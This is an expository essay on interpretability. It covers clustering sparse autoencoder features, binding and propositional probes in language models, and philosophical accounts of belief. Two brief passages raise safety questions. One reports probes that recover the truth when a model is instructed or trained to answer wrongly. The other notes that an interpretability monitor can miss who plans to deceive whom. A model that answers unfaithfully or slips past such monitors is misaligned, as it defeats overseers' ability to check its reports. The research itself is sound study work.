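Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compare phi and Jaccard with three other measures. The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared tokens by the sum of the two totals. The overlap coefficient divides the shared tokens by the smaller total. Simple matching is the fraction of tokens on which both features are active or both are inactive. The table applies all five measures to the example and to two more invented pairs. The first pair is two independent features, each active on 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens. The second is a feature for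 the Eiffel Tower, active on 10 tokens, and a feature for Paris, active on those 10 and 190 others.

| Measure | A and B | Two frequent, independent features | Eiffel Tower and Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.69 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Jaccard | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Two features can get a high score just because each is often active. The two independent features have a higher Jaccard overlap than A and B, even though knowing that one is active doesn't help predict whether the other is. Simple matching instead gives rare features high scores, because it counts the times both are inactive. Phi corrects for how often each feature is active, so it is the safest default of the five.

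Phi, however, can understate the link between features whose frequencies differ greatly. The Eiffel Tower feature is never active without the Paris feature, yet their phi is only 0.22, so a researcher who keeps only pairs above 0.5 would separate them. The overlap coefficient is more informative for a specific concept within a broader one, provided that the broader feature isn't active nearly everywhere.

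### Lobes for code and English

The counts also depend on whether "together" means on the same token, in the same sentence or anywhere in the same document. Li and colleagues counted features as active together if they were active in the same block of 256 tokens, roughly a page of text. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 sparse features were active in each block. They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the features as points joined by links of different strengths and divides them into groups with few strong links between them.

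With two groups, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other features for English text. With three, the English group split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers. These groups are called lobes, by analogy with the brain. A page-long window suits this kind of grouping because features that belong to the same sort of document tend to occur together within it, but it is too coarse to show that two features were active in the same sentence.

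The method returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting three lobes is not evidence that the model has three. Researchers can repeat the clustering with different numbers of groups and see which groups persist, as the code and mathematics lobe did. They can also shuffle each feature's activity separately across the blocks, which preserves how often the feature is active but breaks its connections to other features. The algorithm will still return three groups from the shuffled data, but features within real groups should be much more strongly connected to each other than features within those.

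Li and colleagues also tested whether features that are active together have similar directions. They clustered the same features using only the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they found after shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it performed 74 standard deviations better than in the same test on random directions. Of the five measures, phi produced the lobes that matched the geometry best.

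These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match. With 16,000 features in two equal lobes, even guessing the right lobe 55 per cent of the time would be more than 12 standard deviations above chance. The experiment establishes that broad functional groups occupy partly different regions of activation space.

### The neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge

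Researchers can also compare directions one feature at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic describes a distance between features based on which neurons appear in their activation patterns. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers found features for Alcatraz Island, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake, California governor Gavin Newsom, and *Vertigo*, a film set in San Francisco.

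A neighbourhood can also form around an abstract idea. The neighbourhood of a feature for "inner conflict" included features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". These concepts share few words, so clustering by vocabulary alone would probably not group them. Anthropic concludes that the arrangement of features corresponds, at least somewhat, to human notions of similarity.

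The map is a good illustration of conceptual resonance, but its labels come from the examples that activate each feature most strongly. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. If the neighbouring features behave the same way, the map makes the model's activity look tidier than it is. As with single units, the remedy is to also read examples that produce weaker activations, for several members of the cluster.

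Closeness can also reflect properties unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues looked for a consistent step from countries to their capitals, with the difference between Austria and Vienna parallel to the difference between Switzerland and Bern. In the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2b, the pattern was poor, largely because the main direction of variation tracked word length and "Switzerland" is a long word. The pattern became much clearer after they removed such directions using a method that relied on the known categories of word pairs. This is a reasonable way to test a suspected relation, but the pairs used to choose the directions shouldn't also be used to test it.

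### Clusters of a few features

Narrower windows produce smaller clusters. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, counting two features as active together only if they were active on the same token. They scored each pair by Jaccard overlap and linked the pairs in a network. They then removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Some pairs were active together more often than they would be if they were independent, and many were active together less often.

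One cluster in GPT-2 Small had a "hub" feature connected to seven "spokes", each of which responded to one day of the week. On its own, the hub looked like another feature for Tuesday, but within the cluster it turned out to mark whether the day's name had a space before it. Examining a feature within its cluster can therefore correct a misleading label. When Clarke and colleagues plotted the combined activity of all eight features, the days formed a ring in their usual order.

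Another cluster, in Gemma-2-2b, included a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of". Intermediate phrases activated both in different proportions. The "some of" feature was stronger for "many of", and the "all of" feature was stronger for "almost all of". An account of what the model represents therefore has to include how strongly each feature is active, because a list of the active features would miss the difference between "many" and "almost all".

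The method also left out obvious members. A cluster for number words ran from "two" to "ten" but had no feature for "one". The researchers trained a classifier to detect number words from "one" to "ten", and the feature whose direction best matched the classifier's was the missing one, for "one". This feature was rarely active alongside the others, so counting joint activations excluded it, but grouping by direction would probably have included it. A similar cluster for months had no feature for May, although the autoencoder had one.

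The limit of 200 members also shaped the results. In Gemma-2-2b, many features were active on the marker that opens each text. This created strong links between features with nothing else in common, and the search for a cutoff settled on a very high threshold. Clarke and colleagues therefore ignored such markers when counting. They also found that clusters in GPT-2 Small became smaller as the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 features. Cluster size therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and the analysis needs to be repeated with several dictionary sizes before cluster size can be treated as a fact about the model.

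### Separating a shared topic from a direct link

Two features can be active together simply because they occur in the same kind of document. Suppose a collection has 10,000 blocks of text, of which 1,000 are code. Features A and B are each active in half of the code blocks, independently of each other, and in no other blocks. Each is then active in 500 blocks, and both are active in 250. Phi is about 0.47 over the whole collection, which looks like a substantial connection, but it is exactly zero within the code blocks.

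The most direct control is to calculate phi separately for each kind of text. This works when the researcher knows which kinds matter, but a collection can have many overlapping topics that nobody has labelled. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a more general method, the Ising model from physics. They record each feature $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and fit the probability of every combination of active features:

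$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the link that remains between two features after the model has taken the other features into account. In the example, if the dictionary has features that recognise code, they should account for most of the connection between A and B, leaving a coupling close to zero. A topic with no feature of its own in the dictionary can still create a false link.

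### How features divide up years and weekdays

Negative couplings are useful too. Many concepts, such as temperatures, years or days of the week, have values that vary along a line, circle or other simple shape. Researchers call such a shape in activation space a concept manifold. An autoencoder could represent a manifold with a few features that are all active along the whole shape, in varying amounts. It could also give each stretch of the shape its own feature, which is called tiling.

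Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found something between the two. For weekdays, different features responded to different days. For years, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together, a feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s could identify 1987. The features overlapped a good deal, and reconstructing the shape well took many more of them than such a simple shape requires.

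Tiling is hard to detect by counting how often features are active together. Suppose that features for Monday and Tuesday are each active on 100 of 10,000 tokens and never on the same one. Independent features would overlap on only about one token, so phi is −0.01, almost the same as for two unrelated features. With far more text, the lack of overlap would become clear evidence that the two features exclude each other, but phi would stay near zero. A method that joins only features with high phi scores would therefore separate the days of the week. The Ising method can group them because it treats a strong negative coupling as a sign of a connection. In the cluster that Clarke and colleagues found, the day features were linked through the hub.

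Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures for recovering such groups, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three concepts, as did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to separate them. The test covered only nine features, but this failure is easy to understand because features for different parts of a curved shape need not point in the same direction.

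This is compatible with the finding that features in the same lobe have similar directions, because the two results concern different scales. Li and colleagues found agreement between very large groups, and they limit their conclusion to a "coarse enough scale". A feature's direction can help show whether it belongs with code or English without showing whether it belongs with days or temperatures.

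The Ising method also found a group nobody had specified in advance, which tracked the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings. Tiling is another reason features change with the seed, since the same circle can be tiled in many equally good ways.

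### Groups created by massive activations

Some kinds of feature group appear in every autoencoder, but the features in them can differ. Many transformers have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variation in a model's activations along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce that direction, but it can do so with one feature or with many partly aligned features whose other components cancel out.

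The TopK autoencoders in the study usually used many features, which differed from run to run. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. So choosing which features to cluster by ranking their importance can select mostly features that depend on the random seed.

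Delisle and Tan studied individual features and did not cluster them, but their results imply a risk for clustering. Two features that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the dominant direction, and nothing else in common, have a similarity of about 0.5 with each other. They may also be active on the same tokens, as in Llama 3.1 8B, where 62 such features were active almost exclusively at the first position. Grouping features by direction and grouping them by co-activation would then both support a cluster that represents no concept, so agreement between the two methods is not a sufficient check.

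Leaving out the first position helps in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent. Removing the direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards is more reliable. In the models where important features were unusually unstable, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing autoencoder, a researcher can exclude the features aligned with the dominant direction, which made up less than 4 per cent of the active dictionary in every model tested. The two Gemma models were the least affected, so this problem is less likely to explain the lobes in Gemma-2-2b.

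### Features with the same role in a circuit

A circuit that traces one answer through a model may contain hundreds of features from many layers. Researchers often sort them by hand into "supernodes", like the groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) automate this step in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They argue that decoder vectors are a poor guide for comparing features across layers, because each autoencoder learned its vectors from a different set of activations.

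Their method represents a feature by the token positions where it is most active, weighted by how active it is there. It describes each position by the model's activations at all layers, so that features from different layers can share one space. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of positions into the other. Suppose the positions lie on a line, and one feature is active equally at 0 and 10 while another is active only at 5. Both have an average position of 5, so comparing averages would not distinguish them. But turning one distribution into the other means moving everything by 5, so the method treats them as different.

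For the same Dallas question, the method produced groups similar to the ones people had made by hand. Like an automatic label, the method doesn't account for the features' later effects. Two features that were active at the same positions to the same degree would have a distance of zero, even if one made "Austin" more likely and the other made it less likely. To establish that features share a role, a researcher also has to compare their effects, for example by changing each feature and recording how the answer changes.

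### What a good cluster establishes

Suppose a cluster for the Eiffel Tower, Paris and French landmarks reappears with new seeds and other dictionary sizes, persists within a single kind of text, is more cohesive than clusters from shuffled data, and remains when the researcher removes the dominant direction. That would be good evidence that the model's features for these concepts are related.

Concepts can be related in different ways. The Golden Gate Bridge and Gavin Newsom are connected through a place. Monday and Tuesday are alternatives, and their features belong together partly because they are rarely active on the same word. "Some of" and "all of" express different quantities, and swapping them can make a true sentence false. A cluster can therefore group concepts used in incompatible claims without supporting any of those claims.

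A cluster also summarizes activations across many texts. The phi score between the features for Paris and the Eiffel Tower comes from thousands of tokens, and it stays the same whether the next sentence places the tower in Paris or in Rome. Evidence that the model represents what that particular sentence claims has to come from the model's activations on that sentence.

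## Testing whether a cluster carries a proposition or only a topic

Unlike the topic "the Eiffel Tower and Paris", the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gives each concept a role, can be negated, and would be false in some circumstances, such as if engineers moved the tower to Rome.

Chalmers similarly distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which looks for its attitudes to propositions. Only propositional interpretability can distinguish between his examples "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". The methods for finding clusters are mostly conceptual.

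Chalmers counts map-like states as having content, so he does not require every proposition to resemble a sentence. A map can be wrong about where a river runs even though it has no subject or verb. A good test therefore checks whether the activations differ when the claims differ, without assuming the model stores anything like words in order.

### Binding with vectors

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then have the same vector because they contain the same words, so no later step can distinguish them.

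Tensor products solve this problem by giving each role a vector as well, say (1, 0) for the agent, who does the biting, and (0, 1) for the patient, who gets bitten. To bind a word (the "filler") to a role, one multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a matrix. The code for the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

$$\text{dog bites man:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

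$$\text{man bites dog:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first matrix by the agent vector gives (1, 0), the dog. Multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), the man. The role vectors need not be at right angles. If the patient vector were (1, 1), multiplying by (1, −1) would still recover the agent, because the product of (1, −1) with the agent vector is 1 and with the patient vector is 0. The drawback is that the code is large, since word vectors of 1,000 numbers and role vectors of 10 need a code of 10,000.

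This scheme came out of a dispute about whether neural networks could be models of thought. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by constituent structure, the idea that thoughts are built from parts and that mental processes respond to how the parts are combined. Because the two thoughts have the same parts, a mind that can form one can form the other. They held that networks of simple connected units lack this structure, and that a network which had it would only be a new way of implementing a symbolic system.

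Paul Smolensky replied with tensor products, which represent a structure as a sum of fillers bound to roles, although each number in the code can belong to many fillers and roles at once. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a sum are not present in the way words are present in a sentence, and so cannot cause anything. Researchers can test part of this objection in an actual network by changing one supposed constituent and checking whether the output changes to match.

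### Filler-role codes in language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether language models use codes of this kind. All their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained an encoder that took the three word-role pairs, formed the tensor product and applied a linear map to predict the model's activation at the full stop. The encoder accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in these activations in three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters.

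This fit is weaker evidence of systematicity than it may seem, because an encoder with long enough word vectors could also reproduce unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", with no shared constituent for "actor". In an exploratory experiment that bears more directly on systematicity, Zhang and McCoy left some word-role pairs out of the training data. The encoder still worked for those pairs, so what it had learned about a word in one role carried over to another.

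Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the model uses these parts. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the next word should be "actor". Researchers can change the model's answer by copying in activations from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change in activations from the encoder's vectors for the two subjects. Across layers and word positions, the effects of the calculated changes had a correlation above 0.999 with the effects of copying.

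But the researchers chose the roles by hand. The subject of every sentence they encoded is also both the second word and the agent, so a code for word position would fit these results equally well.

### Tags for matching pairs

Roles are not enough to identify who did what when a text makes two claims of the same kind. Suppose Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. A code that records only that there are two residents, Alice and Bob, and two countries, France and Thailand, stays the same if Alice and Bob swap countries.

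Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models handle this with something like matching luggage tags. The activation at each name or country is roughly the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for a tag:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$$

Bob and Thailand both have tag 1 instead of tag 0. When asked where Bob lives, the model retrieves the country with the same tag as Bob.

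Addition works here because the sums stay at separate word positions. Adding all four activations together would give the same total no matter which person was paired with which country. A cluster built from features that are active somewhere on the same page has the same problem, because pooling the positions discards the tags even if the model has them.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then used this difference to swap the countries' tags in LLaMA 30B without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the names' tags instead had nearly the same effect. Swapping both sets made the tags match again, and accuracy returned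 to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead of the tag difference had almost no effect.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) built on this to read whole propositions from Tulu-2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each input text states the country, job and favourite food of two people, so it contains six propositions. The method has four steps.

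1. Separate probes look for names, countries, jobs and foods. At each word position, a probe compares the activation with a direction for every item on its list and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. The researchers find the part of activation space that holds the tags. They move both tags to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess which country belongs to whom. They then calculate which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would do most to restore the right answer. About 50 of the 5,120 dimensions are enough.
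3. They score how well any two positions $s$ and $t$ match within that subspace: $d(s,t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$. The columns of $U$ are the subspace's directions, and $S$ weights them by their effect on binding.
4. For each country, job or food, a lookup program picks the name with the highest score and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model directly. The table gives the share of texts with all six propositions right and the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct set divided by the number in at least one of them.

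| Text | All six right: probes | All six right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The overlap scores need a baseline. A method that detected concepts perfectly but assigned them all to the same person would get three propositions right and three wrong, for an overlap of 3/9 = 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on the templates was also 0.33. So the 0.90 on stories reflects success at binding.

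The misleading instruction ruined the model's answers but left the probes' output unchanged. This is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the model represents the text faithfully and then responds unfaithfully. The evidence is weaker for the model they trained to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes' output had an overlap of 0.68 with the correct propositions, which would mean nearly five of six right and is well above the baseline, but the probes recovered all six in only 9 per cent of texts, down from 26. In a further test on gender stereotypes, the probes were also biased, though less than the model's answers, so some of the bias may already be present in the binding.

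These propositions describe what a text says, which the model need not accept as true. The probes also infer the relation from the kind of word, so a country always yields "LivesIn". "Carol has never lived in Italy" would presumably produce LivesIn(Carol, Italy) too. The method handles role assignment, which is one requirement for a proposition, but leaves negation untested.

### Longer lists and unfamiliar words

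A tag is hard to distinguish from a record of order when there are only two people, because the first name usually goes with the first country. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a subspace that mainly encodes order of mention and is crucial to binding. Feng and colleagues found that their own subspace partly captures order too. Their subspace also paired the words correctly in the single sentence "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so it does not just mark sentence boundaries.

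Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 pairs to test what an activation encodes. For example, in one text Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last word of the second text into the first. If the copied activation encodes a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair. If it encodes Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the answer already found, the answer should be "pie".

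The nine models tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of all three. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a 20-pair list it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2b's behaviour. A binding method that works for two people may therefore rely on order and fail on a longer text.

Overall similarity between activations is a poor test of whether a model represents who did what to whom in a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared "the lawyer saved the author" with the passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed claim, "the author saved the lawyer". In four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the activations for the original were closer to those for the reversed claim than to those for the passive version. People rated the original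 as more similar to the passive version. The researchers did find some information about roles in certain attention heads.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (November 2026) reported much higher figures from larger models in *A Bag of Concepts?*. They varied role, word order and grammatical construction separately, and a linear probe on the final position identified the roles with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989 for word pairs it had been trained on. When they trained it on pairs such as doctor and nurse and tested it on a new pair such as driver and passenger, accuracy fell to 0.283, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

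That looks like a failure of systematicity, but a tensor-product code would also make it hard for such a probe to transfer. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the code by

$$(\text{doctor} - \text{nurse})(\text{agent} - \text{patient})^\top$$

and a probe trained on this pair learns to detect that particular change. For the driver and the passenger, the first bracket is different. If the two word differences are unrelated, the probe will miss the second change even though the role vectors are identical. This would explain accuracy near chance, though not below it, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing set-up. Role tags added at the word itself should transfer more easily. There the accuracy on new pairs was 0.59 to 0.64, so the evidence for a general code for "agent" in these models is still thin.

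Dawlah and colleagues also applied the probe to a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had used to put what a model is processing into words. Accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59, slightly worse than for a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only this part could show that *model*, *user*, *plan* and *deceive* are active without showing who plans to deceive whom. The probe could still recover the roles almost perfectly from the rest of the stream, so a cluster can lack information that the model holds elsewhere in the stream.

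### Running the minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in the Eiffel Tower" are an imperfect pair because they differ in word order as well as roles, and the second is absurd. A unit that responds differently to them could be responding to the word order or the absurdity. Four sentences about ordinary objects avoid both problems.

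| Sentence | Named first | Verb | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is in the bag. | box | is in | box |
| The bag contains the box. | bag | contains | box |
| The bag is in the box. | bag | is in | bag |
| The box contains the bag. | box | contains | bag |

A unit that tracks the claim responds one way to the first two sentences and another way to the last two. A unit that tracks only word order, only the verb, or the sum of a score for each would not group the sentences this way.

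The researcher would write many such sets with different nouns, and keep some nouns and constructions back for testing. They would compare activations at the end of the sentence, because these models process text from left to right and the activation at "box" in the first sentence can't reflect the later word "bag". They would also compare individual units, and individual words in case they carry role tags.

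Any comparison also needs a baseline for harmless changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) added up to five adjectives before the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20 to 60 per cent of the sparse features that had been active on the noun switched off. If inserting "not" switches off 30 per cent of a Paris cluster, the result means little until the researcher knows how much switches off for "The old Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

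Negation, which also causes trouble for probes that try to separate true from false statements, needs two controls. The first, "It is not false that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", contains "not" but keeps the claim. The second, "The Eiffel Tower is outside Paris", denies the claim without using "not". With these controls, the seven test sentences could give several patterns.

| Pattern | What it supports |
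|---|---|
| Same activity on all seven | A topic |
| Changes with "not" or a question mark, whatever the sentence is about | A response to wording |
| Changes when the roles swap, and on none of the others | A relation with its roles filled, unmarked for affirmation or denial |
| Changes with denial however worded, but not when the roles swap | Denial, with no record of who or what fills each role |
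| Changes with denial and when the roles swap, but not for the question, story, Marie or French | A proposition, separate from any attitude to it |
| Active only on the plain statement and the French | A proposition together with the fact that the text asserts it |

A cluster that stays active when a sentence is negated may still represent a proposition. If propositions have parts, "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" contains the proposition that the tower is in Paris and adds a negation. The cluster could represent that proposition while other units represent the negation. Researchers should look for those units and test them together with the cluster before concluding that the model has lost the distinction between the claim and its denial.

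For the sentence about Marie, the model may also need to bind the content to the person who holds it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this in stories where characters see different events. In that proposal, the model tags the character, the object and the object's state by order of mention and binds the three together. If so, a cluster that responds only to the content would not encode whose belief it is.

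### Whether the probe does the assembling

A probe can succeed by computing something that the model never computes. A powerful enough classifier could work out who lives where from the words of a text alone, and the classifier would then have done all the inference. So a successful probe might show only that the activations preserve the information needed to infer a proposition.

The experimenter often supplies much of the structure. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Its probe compared the activations at the words introducing a beaker with candidate descriptions of that beaker's contents, and picked the best match. The researchers provided the candidates, chose where to look and built in the rule that each beaker has one state at a time. Similarly, in the method of Feng and colleagues, the lookup program joins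 the name to the country.

The board game Othello provides a clearer case. Chalmers recounts that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play it, then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. The objection applies directly because the list of moves determines the position on the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the board from any activations that preserve the moves.

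In an intervention, the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece on the square e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network's next moves suited the altered board. The probe's own calculations cannot explain this, because the network never uses the probe. Something in those activations represents what is on the square, and the network uses it to choose a move.

Even so, the probe's labels may not match the network's own categories. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple linear probes read the board far better when the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". A probe that outputs "black on e4" has to combine "mine on e4" with the fact that it is black's turn, so the experimenter's proposition is partly a translation of how the network represents the board.

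A similar conclusion applies to the propositional probes. When Feng and colleagues swapped the contents of the binding subspace between two names, the model's answers switched too. This worked even for a third person, although they had found the subspace using texts about two. The model therefore uses the tags, but it may combine a name and a country only when a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-70B processed texts about objects moving between boxes, it had no consistent representation of all the boxes' contents at the final word.

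Denying that the model represents where Alice lives just because it joins the parts late seems too strict. Changing one tag changes which claim the model's answers agree with, which is much of what we would expect from a representation of the claim. But if this counts as a representation, its content is spread over at least two word positions, and a cluster measured at either one would contain only part of it.

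### A single feature for a whole claim

Researchers extracted a feature for unsafe code from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Chalmers suggests that it may encode the proposition that some code is unsafe. The feature's activity is a single number with no constituents, but it could still encode a proposition. A car's oil light can be wrong even though it only turns on or off, because the manufacturer has fixed what the light is about. Similarly, the feature's position in the text could supply the subject, "this code", and its activity could supply "is unsafe".

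Minimal pairs can test this reading. A feature for the topic of software security should be active on an essay about security that contains no code. If the feature instead represents the claim that a program is insecure, it should be active on a flawed program that never mentions security. It should then switch off when a programmer repairs the flaw, even if a comment beside the code still describes it as dangerous. The test should also include programs that safely use a command known to be risky, since the feature might respond only to the command.

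Few propositions could have a feature of their own. The 82 words in Zhang and McCoy's template produce nearly 30,000 different sentences, and each would need its own feature. If features instead stood for words in particular roles, such as "actor as subject", 159 would cover all the sentences. Chalmers rules out single units encoding every proposition. A dedicated feature is most plausible for a claim that recurs constantly in the same form, as "this code is unsafe" might. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could be common enough, but its feature would have to respond to "Paris contains the Eiffel Tower" and stay inactive on a sentence that merely mentions the tower and the city.

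## Choosing a standard for belief

A cluster that encodes the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might represent only a supposition or someone else's belief. Whether it encodes one of the model's own beliefs depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some accounts treat a belief as a state that a researcher could find by looking inside the model, while others define it by how the model is disposed to behave.

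### Belief as a stored representation

According to representationalism, believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris means having an internal representation that has that content and plays a particular role in reasoning and action. The role matters as much as the content, because imagining rain involves the same content as believing it is raining but doesn't lead someone to take an umbrella. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism but describes it, in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), as probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy.

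On this account, belief requires some internal representation, but that representation need not be a neuron cluster. It could be spread across weights and word positions that no clustering method would group together. A cluster would be sufficient for belief if it had the right content and functioned as a belief. Finding that neurons are active together doesn't establish either condition, so a newly found cluster is only a candidate.

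### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. To believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is likewise to be disposed to say so when asked, to infer that it is in France, to go to Paris to see it, and to feel surprised if told it is in Rome.

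He argues that this is what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina and Jordan say, infer, do and feel the same things about the tower, but Jordan's brain works completely differently. We could say that Trina "believes" the tower is in Paris and Jordan "schmelieves" it. But we would then need another word for what they have in common, and we would use that word most of the time, because we seldom know how anyone's brain works.

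If belief is a pattern of dispositions, a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but can still be evidence of it. If changing the cluster alters the model's answers, inferences and plans together, the cluster helps explain the pattern and may help predict untested cases. Researchers can also measure the dispositions directly. For example, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether models that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings.

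Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects to relying on behaviour. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to cues that his handler gave unintentionally. We can trust behavioural tests for children and crows because we have independent evidence that their brains resemble those of human adults, but we have no such evidence for language models.

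A dispositionalist can reply that Hans never had the right dispositions, since he would fail whenever nobody in view knew the answer. This is a good reply, but finding such a failure requires thinking of the right test, and a model trained on much of the internet has many more shortcuts available than a horse does. Looking inside the model is therefore useful even to a researcher who thinks belief consists entirely of dispositions.

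### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a system's beliefs are the ones it has under the best interpretation of it as a rational agent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites a version in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

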